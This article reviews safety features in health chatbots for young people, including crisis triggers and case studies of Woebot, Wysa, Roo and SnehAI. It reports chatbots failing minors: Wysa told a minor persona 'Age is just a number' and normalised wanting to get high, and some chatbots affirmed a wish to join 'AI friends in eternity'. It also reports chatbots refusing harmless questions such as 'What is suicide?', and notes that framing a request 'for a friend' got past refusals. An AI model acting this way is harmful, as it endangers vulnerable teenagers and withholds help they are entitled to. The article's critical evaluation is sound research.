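# Safety features in health chatbots for young people: disclaimers, helpline referrals and what happens without them

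## What the safety features are and how they are triggered

Young people ask chatbots about low mood, sex, food, drugs and self-harm. Some developers have added safety features for when an answer from software is not enough, such as a notice that the chatbot is not a clinician or the number of a crisis line.

Much of the public concern about missing features goes back to a few deaths. Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues (2026), in *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, describe a 14-year-old who died by suicide in 2024 after months of conversation with a chatbot. It had discussed suicide with him at length without encouraging him to speak to a professional or to his family. Their paper reviews the research on how chatbots respond to suicidal users. (All four work at Crisis Text Line, an American text helpline, so they know referrals from the receiving end.)

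### How many young people ask

The best recent figure for the United States comes from *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 1,009 people aged 12 to 21 in November 2025. It found that 19.2%, equivalent to about 8 million people nationally, had ever asked a chatbot for advice when feeling sad, angry, nervous or stressed. Of those, 42.8% did so at least monthly, nearly two-thirds had told nobody about it, and only 16.4% had told a trusted adult such as a parent, teacher or physician. The same team's earlier survey, *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents*, used slightly different wording in February and March 2025 and found that 13.1% had asked.

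Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) reports a March 2026 survey of 1,204 American children aged 9 to 17. Among those who used AI, 57% had asked it about their health or body, and 37% had discussed feelings or personal problems with it. The share who had asked about their health or body rose with age, from 42% of 9- to 12-year-olds to 75% of 16- and 17-year-olds.

Other surveys give very different numbers. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports that 12% of Americans aged 13 to 17 had used chatbots for emotional support or advice. In England and Wales, a charity's survey of 11,000 teenagers found that 25% had used them for mental health support in the past year, according to The Independent's *One in four teens turning to AI chatbots for mental health support*. *General-purpose AI as a source of mental health support amongst 24,000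 adolescents* (Okechukwu, Bear and colleagues, 2026) found a share of only 2.7% among 24,132 pupils and college students in England in early 2025.

Okechukwu and colleagues suggest that framing explains part of the gap. Most surveys ask what people use AI for and list mental health as one of several uses. Theirs asked where students had found mental health support and listed AI beside websites, school staff and specialist services. This explanation is plausible, but the charity also seems to have asked about chatbots as one of several online sources of support, so framing is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Timing must matter too, because the American figure rose quickly within a single year. Probably between a tenth and a quarter of teenagers in these countries now use chatbots for mental health support, though the share depends heavily on the question asked.

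The surveys agree more on who these users are. In the English data, students who had ever self-harmed had 1.39 times the odds of using AI for support, after adjustment for other factors, and those with more symptoms of depression and anxiety were also more likely to use it. *One in four students turn to AI for mental health support* (2026) reports a University of Bath survey of 2,020 students. A quarter had used generative AI for mental health support within six months, compared with more than a third of those with very low wellbeing. Young people who bring their troubles to a chatbot are therefore more likely than their classmates to need a crisis line at some point, though these findings don't show that chatbots make anyone worse.

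### Kinds of chatbot

A youth health chatbot is designed to give young people health information or support. *Artificial intelligence and immersive technologies for LGBTQ+ youth*, a narrative review, describes one example, REALbot, which serves LGBTQ+ teenagers in the rural United States through Facebook and Instagram. Twenty of them tried it for a week in an early study.

General assistants, such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, are chatbots that answer questions on many subjects, including health. They get most of the traffic. In a Common Sense Media poll, 40% of children named ChatGPT as the AI they used most often. A safety feature that exists only in purpose-built health chatbots will therefore miss most of the young people who ask a chatbot about health.

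Companion chatbots, such as Character.AI and Replika, offer friendship, romance or role-play. According to Zuromski and colleagues, they tend to do worse than general assistants when researchers test them with adolescent crises, and they refer users to help less often. The reviewers attribute this to design, since a product that depends on long, emotionally close conversations is poorly suited to interrupting them to give out a helpline number.

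Chatbots of all these types also differ in how they produce replies. In a scripted chatbot, people have written every reply in advance. *Evaluation of the Current State of Chatbots for Digital Health* (Xue, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) explains that users of such a chatbot mostly pick from menus or type something that fits a predefined rule, and open conversation is hardly possible. A generative chatbot composes each reply afresh using a large language model, a program that has learned from enormous amounts of text. Hybrid chatbots use machine learning to interpret what the user types and then select a reply that a person wrote.

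The developer of a scripted chatbot can check the helpline number once and know that every user will see it correctly, but the script still has to recognise when a user needs it. A generative chatbot can handle phrasings nobody foresaw, but nobody checks its reply before the teenager reads it. Xue and colleagues tested 36 health chatbots of various kinds in a review that ran to March 2023, and only 16 dealt effectively with a user who expressed suicidal thoughts. That count predates nearly all the models that young people use today.

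### The four features

A *disclaimer* is a notice that the chatbot is not a clinician and does not replace one. It might read, "I can tell you what often causes this kind of pain, but I'm not a doctor, and you may need to see one."

A *non-human notice* reminds users that they are talking to software: "You're chatting with a computer program. There is no person typing." It is easy to confuse with a medical disclaimer, but the two address different mistakes. A fifteen-year-old girl may know that she is talking to a machine and still trust its advice on a dose as she would a pharmacist's.

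A *helpline referral* gives the user contact details for a crisis line, a text line or an emergency service: "It sounds as if you might be thinking about ending your life. You can call or text 988 right now." (988 is the American suicide and crisis line.) Some referrals are only text, while others include a link that the user can tap to start the call or open a chat with a counsellor.

An *adult alert* is a message that the system sends to a parent, carer or professional when a young user seems at risk. For example, it might read, "A recent conversation on Maya's account suggests she may be in danger of hurting herself. Please check on her now." It is the only one of the four features that reaches someone outside the conversation, so the system needs an adult's contact details and some reason to believe that the user is a minor. It also has a drawback that the others do not, because fear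 that parents will find out is one reason suicidal teenagers do not seek help.

### What sets a feature off

The simplest safety feature is fixed text, which needs no trigger. The developer puts it on the sign-up screen, under the typing box or at the start of each session, and every user sees it, whatever they ask. Because the text doesn't change in response to what a user types, a boy asking about acne and a boy planning to hurt himself read the same line, possibly weeks before it becomes relevant.

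A keyword list is the oldest way to react to what a user writes. The developer chooses words and phrases, and the software checks each message for them. If it finds a match, it sends a prepared text, sometimes in place of the normal reply. This takes a few lines of code, and anyone can read the list to see why the feature appeared.

A crisis classifier does the same job based on what a message means. Developers either train a program to reproduce the labels people have given to messages, crisis or not crisis, or give a language model written criteria and have it do the labelling. The classifier gives each new message a score, and any score above a threshold the developer has set triggers the feature. Some classifiers process one message at a time and others process the conversation so far, and this choice matters a great deal with teenagers.

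Finally, a generative chatbot may have no separate trigger. Its developer has trained or instructed the language model to mention a crisis line when a user seems to be in danger, and any referral is part of the model's reply. This arrangement is the most flexible and the least predictable. Zuromski and colleagues cite research in which chatbots gave crisis resources in some lower-risk scenarios but omitted them in more obvious high-risk ones. They also cite a test of 29 chatbots in which most offered emergency resources, but the details were often wrong. The way a user frames a question can also switch the behaviour off. Researchers who posed as a 13-year-old found that after a refusal, adding that the question was "for a presentation" or "for a friend" was often enough to get past it.

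Real products combine these mechanisms. A general assistant may show a fixed disclaimer under the typing box, run a classifier in the background and rely on the model to bring up a helpline by itself. An outside observer often cannot tell which mechanism produced a given message.

### Misses and false alarms

Any trigger that reacts to what users write can miss a real crisis or raise a *false alarm* by flagging a harmless message. *Sensitivity* is the share of crisis messages that the trigger flags, so a trigger with a sensitivity of 87% flags 87 of every 100 messages from users in crisis and misses 13. *Specificity* is the share of harmless messages that it leaves alone, so a specificity of 95% means five false alarms for every 100 harmless messages.

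Those percentages come from a real classifier, though it had the easier task of identifying any conversation about mental health, whether or not the user was in crisis. In *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations*, McBain, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to find such conversations among some 620,000 public ChatGPT transcripts. Measured against human judgments of a sample of 370 conversations, the model had a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 95%. Of the conversations it flagged, 67% were about mental health.

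The one-in-three share of false alarms depends on how common the classifier's target is. The published rates imply that about a tenth of the sample concerned mental health, and crises are far rarer. Suppose that 100 messages in 100,000 come from users in crisis, and that a crisis classifier performs exactly as well. It would catch 87 of them but also flag 5% of the other 99,900, or 4,995 messages, so fewer than two flags in a hundred would be real. The developer can raise the threshold to reduce false alarms, but the classifier will then miss more real crises. The right balance depends on the feature, because an unneeded helpline number irritates the user for a moment, while an unneeded adult alert leads a mother to think her child may be suicidal.

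Keyword lists often miss teenagers' messages that suggest risk and flag harmless ones. A list containing "suicide", "kill myself", "self-harm" and "want to die" would miss a boy who writes "they'd all have a nicer christmas if i wasn't around" and a girl who asks who would look after her dog if something happened to her. It would flag "we have to write about suicide in Romeo and Juliet by Friday" and "that maths test made me want to die". Longer lists catch more warning signs but also flag more harmless messages. If "wasn't around" is added, the boy gets a referral, but so does a teenager who writes that their mum wasn't around to make dinner.

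Language models handle such sentences better, though not reliably. In one study that Zuromski and colleagues review, researchers posing as a teenage girl told chatbots that she wanted to join her "AI friends in eternity", and 30% of the chatbots supported the wish. In another, the prompts only implied the danger, as when someone who has just lost a job asks about tall bridges, and chatbots responded inappropriately at least 20% of the time. Models also make the opposite mistake. In an earlier test, many refused to answer even "What is suicide?", so a teenager who was writing a school essay or worried about a friend would get no answer.

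Adolescents also tend to disclose gradually. A user might mention on Monday that she has quit the swimming team, on Wednesday that she isn't sleeping, and on Friday that she has given away her headphones. A classifier that processes each message separately would miss the pattern. Zuromski and colleagues argue that detection for young people has to cover the whole conversation and interpret ambiguous remarks in light of earlier ones. They found almost no research on real-time detection in the chatbots the public uses, and none of the studies they reviewed examined real conversations between young people and chatbots. No one outside the companies yet knows how sensitive these systems are with teenagers, and the companies may not know either.

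### Four questions to ask of any feature

There are four separate questions about a safety feature: whether it is built in, whether it appears when a user needs it, whether the user acts on it, and whether the user is better off as a result. People often treat an answer to one as an answer to all four, which causes a lot of confusion in this field.

Researchers can learn whether a chatbot has a helpline referral by reading its documentation or trying it out. To learn whether the referral appears at the right moment, they need real transcripts or test conversations with a simulated user, meaning a person or script that plays a young person. They can tell whether anyone calls the number only from click records, which the companies hold, or by following up with users and helplines. Finding out whether callers end up better off requires comparing them with similar young people who never saw the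 referral.

A chatbot may have a helpline referral but trigger it with a keyword list that misses most of the teenagers it is meant for. A referral that does appear may have no effect. Zuromski and colleagues cite interviews with adults who had turned to chatbots in a crisis. The chatbots had referred them to a crisis line, but none reported using one, and some found the referral itself distressing. The reviewers found no research on whether young people use the resources that chatbots recommend.

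A call to a helpline does not in itself show that the young person was helped. Human text-based crisis services reduce distress in the short term, and young people say they find them helpful, but the reviewers judge that there is insufficient evidence that these services reduce suicidal thoughts and behaviour. When a chatbot alerts an adult, the adult's response can even do harm. If a parent is the reason for the child's distress and confronts the child immediately after reading the alert, the child may be less safe than before.

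## Woebot, Wysa, Roo and SnehAI: health chatbots offered to teenagers

Woebot and Wysa are mental health chatbots that lead users through exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy, a treatment in which people learn to notice and question unhelpful thoughts. In December 2018 the BBC reporter Geoff White tested how each would respond to a child in danger. *Safety*, a section of an online guide to technology in mental health care, recounts the results.

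The BBC posed as a 12-year-old reporting sexual abuse to Woebot. Woebot replied that it was sorry, and that the message showed how much the child cared about connection, which was "really kind of beautiful". When the BBC added that the child was scared, Woebot suggested rewriting the negative thought "so that it's more balanced". The BBC then sent a milder message, saying the child was worried about being pressured into sex, and Woebot replied with a line about a "magic dial" for turning anxiety down to a healthy level. Neither Woebot nor Wysa told the child to seek emergency help. Both also missed signs of eating disorders and drug use.

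Woebot's design helps explain these replies. It was a hybrid chatbot, so people had written the lines and software chose among them. The first line would suit someone lonely or heartbroken, and rebalancing a negative thought is a standard exercise for someone like a student convinced that she will fail every exam. It is a terrible thing to suggest to a child whose "negative thought" is an accurate report of abuse. The replies were wrong because the software had put the message in the wrong category, not because anyone had written something cruel.

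England's Children's Commissioner, the official who represents children's interests, said the flaws meant the chatbots were not "fit for purpose" for children and young people. The North East London NHS Foundation Trust, which was recommending Wysa for children's mental health after testing it with staff and young people, promised to do more testing.

Woebot's makers updated their software and added a check inside the chat that users were 18 or over. Touchkin, which makes Wysa, also promised an update but kept promoting Wysa to teenagers. It argued that Wysa did not increase the risk of self-harm even when it misclassified a user's message. Even if that is true, it doesn't answer the criticism, because a child who reports abuse and gets a relaxation exercise still hasn't been told how to get help.

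### Woebot and Wysa since the test

Woebot later returned to teenagers through health insurers and care providers. By October 2024, Woebot Health (2024) was selling health plans a subscription that covered 13- to 17-year-olds as well as adults. Its sales booklet carried a disclaimer that the apps "do not replace clinical care" and that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US medical device regulator, had not evaluated them. The California Evidence-Based Clearinghouse's entry, *Woebot for Adolescents*, adds that the app does not replace a patient's medication. The company wrote the booklet for insurers, so it is not evidence that teenagers saw the same disclaimer in the app.

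Woebot no longer runs. HLTH's *Woebot Health Is Shutting Down Its App* (2025) reported in April that the company would retire the app on 30 June and that users could download their conversations until then. Aguilar's *What a therapy bot shutdown says about AI regulation* (2025) reported that Woebot's founder, Alison Darcy, blamed the shutdown on the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements.

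Wysa is still available, and its maker reports more than 6 million users in 105 countries. The most detailed recent test of it is in Common Sense Media's *AI Mental Health Apps* (2026), which rated Wysa "Unacceptable" for teenagers. Researchers posed as minors between January and April 2026, and psychiatrists at Stanford reviewed the transcripts. Wysa's minimum age is 13, but it requires no login and never asks users their age.

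Wysa's non-human notice worked well, as the chatbot told users throughout its conversations that it was software, whether or not they asked. Its crisis detection was much worse. When one tester described several signs of an eating disorder that a clinician would recognise, Wysa asked about feelings and offered breathing exercises. Its crisis procedure started only when a tester named a laxative. This looks like a keyword trigger, though an outsider can't be sure.

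Even when Wysa's crisis procedure started, users could easily leave it. The menu for checking whether a crisis is real includes the option "You misunderstood," and testers who chose it after expressing suicidal intent could then change the subject. Clinicians don't accept a single denial from someone who has just talked about suicide. Wysa needs some such exit because false alarms are inevitable, but it could have kept a crisis number on the screen after accepting the correction. According to Common Sense Media, it did not reliably provide a number at all.

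Wysa's maker also offers institutions a separate service for children and young people, with human oversight, a route to clinical care and parental consent. The testers did not try that version, but they did try two rivals that American schools provide to pupils. Alongside is a chatbot that alerts school staff when a pupil seems at risk. On Sonar, trained people write or approve every message with help from AI. In simulated crises on both, a person phoned the test account's guardian and notified the school within 15 minutes of the first disclosure.

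Common Sense Media holds every product to that standard, which is hard for an app to meet if it doesn't know who its users are. A consumer app that collects no names or contacts cannot alert a parent, and some teenagers choose it for that reason. The school products also make mistakes. Alongside labelled at least one disclosure of suicidal thoughts "Risk Level: None", so a counsellor glancing at the dashboard could have missed it. Wysa could still fix its worst failures without identifying its users, because it doesn't need contact details to display a hotline number.

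### Roo

Roo answers questions about sex, relationships and the body. Planned Parenthood, the American reproductive health organisation, launched it in 2019 for 13- to 17-year-olds, though anyone can use it on the web without an account. Work & Co, the design firm that built it, reports 3.5 million conversations since the launch and says 78% of users are aged 13 to 19.

*Enhancing LGBTQ+ Inclusivity in an AI-Powered Sexual Health Chatbot* (Macapagal and colleagues, 2026), a collaboration between Northwestern University and Planned Parenthood, gives the fullest description of how Roo works. Planned Parenthood's staff write a library of responses that follow its medical standards, and Roo scans each question for keywords and picks one. It cannot compose its own answers. If it finds no suitable response, it tells the user so and offers links to further reading and an anonymous live chat with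 a health educator. Roo can also help users find the nearest Planned Parenthood health centre.

Woebot lacked this handover in 2018. When Roo's software fails to recognise a question, it offers the user a person instead of the next exercise. However, that person is an educator, not a crisis counsellor, and the handover works only if the software detects its own failure. For example, a girl might write, "he didn't stop when i told him to, can i get pregnant from one time?" A keyword match on "pregnant" could produce a medically accurate answer about pregnancy that ignores the fact that he didn't stop when she told him to.

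Macapagal and colleagues asked 15 LGBTQ+ teenagers, aged 15 to 18, to try Roo and discuss it for a week on a private server. Some could not tell whether they were dealing with AI, a scripted list of questions or a live human, and this made them trust it less. One called it a "complicated FAQ". Another asked why there were no buttons for sexual assault or miscarriage, and five others endorsed the comment. Such buttons also matter for safety, because a teenager can tap one without having to find the words, and the software doesn't have to interpret a typed message.

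Between May 2023 and October 2024, Planned Parenthood rewrote Roo's introduction to identify the chatbot more clearly as an AI tool with limits, which is a non-human notice and comes close to a disclaimer. It also added entries on sexual assault and miscarriage, along with suggested questions such as "Can I talk to a real person?" that lead to the live educators.

The teenagers had also asked for a live person, a feature that the public version of Roo already had. The researchers had removed the educator chat from the version they tested because contact with an educator could have made the results of a trial they were running harder to interpret. The teenagers clearly wanted the feature, but their comments can't show whether ordinary users have trouble finding it. They were also experienced advisers who had reviewed other materials for the same team, so they probably looked at Roo more critically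 than most visitors would.

Roo handled about 640,000 sessions in 2023 and was still publicly available when the paper appeared in 2026. Planned Parenthood publishes the number of sessions and conversations, but not how often users moved from Roo to an educator.

### SnehAI

SnehAI is a chatbot for young people in India that uses Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. The Population Foundation of India, a non-profit, launched it in 2019 as an offshoot of a television drama about a doctor who returns to her village. *An Artificial Intelligence Chatbot for Young People's Sexual and Reproductive Health* (Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes SnehAI's second version, which ran on Facebook Messenger from April 2020.

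SnehAI introduces itself as Dr Sneha, the heroine of the drama, and mentions that she works in a hospital. It then asks users to choose an option confirming that they understand they are talking to a chatbot, which conflicts with the doctor's greeting they have just read. In a sample of 15,000 typed messages, many users addressed SnehAI as "Dr", "Ma'am ji" or "didi" (older sister), and some wanted to meet her or asked for her WhatsApp number. Perhaps most were playing along, as people do with fictional characters, but confirming that Dr Sneha is software does not correct the impression that the advice is a doctor's.

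SnehAI has referrals to two helplines, but users have to open them from the main menu. One helpline is endorsed by the government and covers family planning and reproductive health, and the other covers gender-based violence. In the version that Wang and colleagues studied, users had to dial the number themselves because they could not start a call from the chat. Neither line specialises in suicide, although the chatbot also covers bullying and mental health.

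A user can type a question at any time. The software first compares it with prepared text patterns, including slang and common misspellings, and if one matches, it gives the corresponding reply. Otherwise it passes the message to a Microsoft language service that guesses what the user wants, and a wrong guess produces a wrong reply.

Wang and colleagues reported that 135,263 people exchanged about 8.2 million messages with SnehAI from May to September 2020. Users visited its content areas 1,430,416 times, and 71,211 of those visits (5%) were to the helplines. The helplines drew more visits than the stories, games or videos, and roughly one visit for every two users. This suggests that young people will look at a helpline page if a chatbot shows them one.

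Users who opened the helpline page didn't necessarily call. The same person could have opened the page several times, and some will have tapped it out of curiosity while exploring the menu. A trial of another chatbot, KokoBot, did track what users did after they clicked.

Of the users, 93% were male and only 9,198 were female, in a country where women made up 22% of Facebook's users. Women and girls are most likely to need the helpline for gender-based violence, but few of them saw it. Some men sent abusive messages, and a few asked about drugging girls who refused sex. The makers monitored and flagged abusive behaviour, but a menu of helplines for people seeking help could not deal with a user who intended to harm someone else.

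According to Population Foundation of India's *SnehAI Aapki Dost*, SnehAI now runs on WhatsApp as well as Messenger, has a voice version on the foundation's website and has 300,000 users. The foundation's fundraising page, *From Chat to Change*, puts the figure above 320,000 and adds that experts review the content. SnehAI now also gives information on online child sexual abuse, according to WeProtect Global Alliance, an organisation that works against such abuse. SnehAI's product page mentions data security and privacy but does not mention crisis detection or helplines. This omission is strange because teenagers who ask about online abuse are more likely than most to be experiencing it.

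Very few sexual-health chatbots have data on what users do after a referral. *Chatbots as frontline educators in sexual reproductive health rights* (Uzoma, Chukwuedo and colleagues, 2026) cites one pilot in clinics and community settings. Over nine months, 425 people used the chatbot, and around 10% later scheduled an appointment. The pilot had no comparison group, so it is unclear how many of them would have booked anyway.

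### What teenagers say they would do

*Adolescent Perceptions of an Online Safety Chatbot* (2026) examined what teenagers thought of a prototype chatbot for young people facing cyberbullying, sextortion (blackmail over sexual images) and similar online harms. The researchers built two versions, one with menus and one that held a conversation, and asked 224 adolescents, with a mean age of 16.8, to try and rate them.

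In both versions, 63% were willing to click on the support links the chatbot recommended. These participants trusted the chatbot more than the others did, by about three-quarters of a standard deviation. Those who clicked also felt better about their decision than those who did not.

A more trustworthy chatbot may get more teenagers to seek help, but the survey can't establish this, because a teenager who is generally open to support might both trust the chatbot and click its links. Clicking a link in a study is also much easier than contacting a service about a real blackmailer, so I would treat 63% as closer to an upper limit than a prediction of how many teenagers would seek help.

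The menu and the conversation did about equally well, so a developer who chooses menus for safety may lose little of users' trust.

Younger children seem to want something similar. In workshops that The Open University reported from late 2019, most children welcomed the idea of a chatbot to help with trouble online because it would not embarrass or judge them. They wanted help to work out how serious a situation was and what to do next. It was mainly the younger ones who imagined turning to it when their parents had let them down or couldn't help.

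### Scripted and generative replies

The BBC's test shows that a scripted chatbot can do harm even though it cannot improvise harmful advice. Each line Woebot sent was harmless on its own and became harmful only as a reply to an abused child. Reviewing the script line by line would not have revealed the problem. Testers would have had to try messages that the writers had not expected.

In recent transcripts, Wysa improvised replies that a clinician would be very unlikely to approve for a library of responses to teenagers. When a tester playing a minor sent romantic messages, it replied that "Age is just a number". When a 13-year-old persona wrote about wanting to get high, it called the wish to relax "totally normal". Wysa also missed the signs of an eating disorder, much as it had in 2018, so more flexible conversation had not made it reliable at detecting problems.

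A less obvious drawback of scripts is that they can leave questions unanswered. The teenagers who tried Roo found that it often had no reply to questions of medium depth, and one said they would rather get no answer than hear that "everybody is different". Teenagers who don't get an answer from Roo can turn to ChatGPT, which several in the group already liked. Others were wary of it, and one warned that it "does literally just lie sometimes".

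One member of the group proposed a compromise: a generative model trained on trusted sexual-health sources, with one button for reporting bad answers and another for reaching a human educator. Uzoma and colleagues also cite work in which connecting a generative model to a structured health database made its answers more reliable. But a database of facts about contraception would not train the model to detect that a user is afraid of her boyfriend. Developers have to build and test that ability separately, however the chatbot produces its replies.

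## A count of safety features in 39 studies of youth mental-health chatbots

Woebot, Wysa, Roo and SnehAI have had more publicity than most chatbots for teenagers, so they may not be typical. Park, Singh and Wisniewski (2025) reviewed 39 studies of mental health chatbots for young people in *Current Landscape and Future Directions for Mental Health Conversational Agents for Youth*. In 21 of them, the researchers did not discuss safety features.

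The review counts only the safety features that researchers reported, and most of the chatbots were still prototypes, so the count is weak evidence that they generally lack safety features. One feature that the review attributes to a chatbot was part of the research procedure.

### How the reviewers counted

In February 2024, Park and colleagues searched four research databases for papers on chatbots, young people and mental health. They found 224 records, or 130 without duplicates. They kept 34 after checking them against their criteria, and found five more in the reference lists of those 34. A paper qualified if it had passed peer review, reported some data and dealt with a fully automated chatbot for adolescents or young adults. They excluded papers in which the chatbot was only one feature of a larger health app.

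One author coded the papers in regular consultation with a second, and the third checked the coding during the write-up. Twelve papers (31%) described a "reminder" that the user was talking to a chatbot and not a human expert, and that chatbots do not replace health care providers. Ten (26%) described emergency contacts, such as a crisis hotline or a referral to a health professional. Two (5%) described an alert to a trusted adult or a care provider. These 24 features came from 18 papers, so most of the 18 reported only one kind.

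The "reminder" code combines a non-human notice with a disclaimer. A chatbot that introduces itself as a robot and never mentions doctors could be coded the same way as one that tells users to see a doctor. So 31% is an upper limit for each feature in these papers, and the share with a proper disclaimer is probably lower. The code for emergency contacts is also broad. It covers both crisis numbers and advice to see a counsellor, which is much less useful at two in the morning.

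The review also contains an error in a summary sentence, which states that "less than half" of the articles discussed safety features but gives the figure as 21 of 39, or 54%. The review's own breakdown shows that 21 papers did not discuss safety features and 18 (46%) did.

### The two adult alerts

*Co-developing a Mental Health and Wellbeing Chatbot With and for Young People* (Grové, 2021) describes one of the two alerts, which is part of a chatbot for Australian teenagers. According to Park and colleagues, the alert goes off when a user types a trigger word such as "self-harm", "suicide", "death", "dead", "kill" or "die". The system then notifies a support person whose identity the developers confirmed when the user consented to take part. This gives the system someone to contact, which most chatbots lack. The teenager presumably also knows from the start who will be notified.

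The trigger words are less suitable. If the software matches single words, "my phone's dead" would send a parent a false alarm. *A Text Message Intervention for Adolescents With Depression and Their Parents* describes a programme with an even more sensitive list, which included "help" and "please". That software only replied with the emergency number and a crisis text line, so false alarms mattered less. Parents who received an alert for every "please" would soon stop reading them.

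Grové's paper covers the first two phases of the project, in which 40 teenagers aged 15 to 17 answered a questionnaire, 15 of them gave interviews, and the team developed the chatbot. The pilot in two secondary schools had not yet taken place, so there is no evidence yet on how often this alert would go off or how the adults would respond.

The other alert comes from Nicol, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chatbot-Delivered Cognitive Behavioral Therapy in Adolescents With Depression and Anxiety*. Between October 2020 and April 2021, they tested an adolescent version of Woebot with 18 patients aged 13 to 17 from primary care clinics around St Louis. They randomly assigned the patients either to use the app or to wait 12 weeks for it. Both groups filled in the PHQ-9 up to six times. This depression survey has nine questions, including one about suicidal thoughts. If an answer raised concern,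 the survey system emailed the research team, and the lead investigator contacted the teenager's primary care provider.

Park and colleagues report that 10 of the 18 participants triggered at least one of these alarms. Nicol and colleagues report 10 of 17, because they excluded one participant who turned out not to meet the entry criteria. Four teenagers triggered one alarm each, four triggered three, and two triggered six, so those two reported suicidal thoughts on every survey. The question covers thoughts of being better off dead as well as thoughts of self-harm, so an alarm did not always mean immediate danger.

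These alerts all came from the survey, not from Woebot, and six of the ten teenagers who triggered them were on the waiting list and did not yet have the app. Park and colleagues count this monitoring twice, as a protection for participants during the research and as an alert feature of the chatbot. If that monitoring is excluded, the only alert feature left is in Grové's chatbot, which had not yet been used in a school. The review therefore contains no example of a chatbot that alerted an adult about a real young person in danger. OpenAI has since added alerts for parents to ChatGPT.

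The survey alerts led a psychiatrist to interview four of the teenagers by phone, discuss their care with their mothers and refer two of the teenagers to a child psychiatrist. This worked because a clinician was responsible for every alert and could follow it up within a day. Few consumer apps have anyone in that role.

Woebot also had its own crisis detection. It looked for concerning language, asked the user to confirm it and gave a local suicide hotline number if needed. Nicol and colleagues don't report how often this happened. Four of the ten teenagers with the app had reported suicidal thoughts on the survey, but the researchers couldn't check whether Woebot gave those four a hotline number because the developer supplied only aggregate usage data without names.

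Nicol and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the app, in combination with clinical care, improved the detection of suicidal thoughts. Their procedure doesn't support this, because the survey detected those thoughts in both groups. Fewer app users than waiting-list patients triggered an alert (four of ten against six of seven), but the waiting-list group was more depressed at the start. The study does suggest that asking about suicidal thoughts helps. The average participant opened Woebot on six days in the first four weeks, and the chatbot could react only to what they chose to type on those days, whereas everyone received the survey question on a schedule.

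According to Park and colleagues, only four of the 39 studies (10%) took steps to protect participants during the research. In one of the others, a trial with university students, the researchers told participants that professionals would phone them if they reported needing emergency help. Ten papers did not mention research ethics. These gaps are worrying because more than half of the teenagers in Nicol's study reported suicidal thoughts, even though the study had excluded anyone with a known history of severe depression. A similar study without monitoring would probably have missed several teenagers who needed a call.

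### What a count of papers can miss

A researcher studying whether students enjoyed a chatbot has little reason to mention a crisis number in its menu. Park and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations that they could code only what the papers reported. But in a results heading, they state that most of the chatbots "did not have the safety features in place", which their data cannot establish.

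Some safety features are also outside the chatbot itself. JEM is a scripted chatbot about body image and eating disorders that users in Australia and Canada open from a web page. The page warns that no human monitors the chat and gives contact details for the emergency services, according to *Body Image and Eating Disorder Education Chatbot, JEM, in Australia and Canada*. Anyone who examined only JEM's script would miss both. JEM's evaluation is too recent to be in the review, but some of the 21 papers that don't mention safety features may describe chatbots that also have them outside the chat.

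Other features are hard to classify. *A Chatbot to Support Young People During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Ludin, Holt-Quick and colleagues, 2022) describes Aroha, a chatbot for 13- to 24-year-olds in New Zealand during lockdown. Its menu included "Get expert help" alongside entries such as "Practice gratitude" and "Protect your sleep". Coders could reasonably disagree about whether "Get expert help" counts as an emergency contact. A young person in trouble had to choose it from the menu, as with SnehAI's helplines.

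Another difficulty is that the review counts papers, not chatbots. Two of the 39 papers are about Aroha, and Park and colleagues cite both as examples of telling users that the chatbot is not human. Two others are about Woebot. The review therefore covers fewer than 39 different chatbots, and fewer than 12 of them have a reminder.

The chatbot was a prototype in 26 of the studies (67%) and a fully functioning system in only seven. A student who tries a prototype once, for half an hour, has less need of a built-in crisis line than a 14-year-old who uses an app alone at night. The low count of safety features is therefore a poor guide to what is in the app stores. It better reflects researchers' tendency to find out whether young people like a chatbot before working on safety.

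None of the 39 studies used a chatbot built on a large language model, so the count does not apply to ChatGPT or other general assistants. Researchers have studied those assistants' disclaimers separately.

Newer products are designed quite differently. *Beyond Simulations* describes Ash, a mental health chatbot built on a language model, which has two separate ways of responding to a crisis. The model can mention a crisis line in its reply, and a crisis classifier checks the user's messages without seeing the model's replies. The classifier's first stage flags a broad range of messages that might suggest suicide or self-harm, and a slower language model then filters out the false alarms. If this second stage confirms the risk, the app shows a banner with crisis resources and a direct route to human support. A count like Park's would give Ash one mark for emergency contacts, and might give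 Aroha the same mark for "Get expert help" in its menu.

### What other reviews found

Testing chatbots can reveal safety features that papers don't mention. Xue and colleagues tested 36 chatbots and found that 16 dealt effectively with suicidal thoughts. Of these, 14 directed the user to a crisis helpline or emergency service, while the other two, Laura and Replika, only asked the user to confirm the suicidal thoughts. So 39% of the 36 chatbots gave a referral when the test called for one, compared with the 26% of papers in Park's review that mention emergency contacts.

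A gap in this direction would be expected if papers leave features out, but the two samples are too different to prove that they do. Xue's chatbots were public products, mostly for a general audience, while Park's were mainly research prototypes for young people. The 39% figure is also generous, because the testers used blunt phrases such as "I wanna kill myself", which even a short keyword list would catch.

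Young people could easily have used the chatbots that failed. Seventeen of the 36 had an app-store rating for all ages and another 10 had one for teenagers, and only eight asked users their age.

Xue and colleagues also found that chatbots which responded to suicidal thoughts had lower user ratings in Apple's app store, though not in Google's. If users do mark apps down for this, developers have a commercial reason to leave the feature out. But the finding is shaky because only 25 of the apps had any ratings, and the statistical model estimated separate effects for more than a dozen features.

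*Digital Conversational Agents for the Mental Health of Treatment-Seeking Youth* (Hawke, Hou and colleagues, 2025) covered only young people in contact with mental health services. One would expect more attention to safety in such a group. The search, updated in March 2025, found ten studies of nine chatbots. Six of the ten studies (60%) described safety features, compared with 46% in Park's review, but the difference means little with so few studies. Five of the ten are also among Park's 39, so the two reviews partly count the same studies.

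Hawke and colleagues counted only one study with a crisis response measure, Nicol's study of Woebot. Yet they also describe a Japanese chatbot for young cancer patients, built on GPT-4, with automated escalation when it detected distress. That sounds like a second crisis response, and it shows how much these totals depend on definitions. Only five patients tried the chatbot, too few to show much about how well the escalation works.

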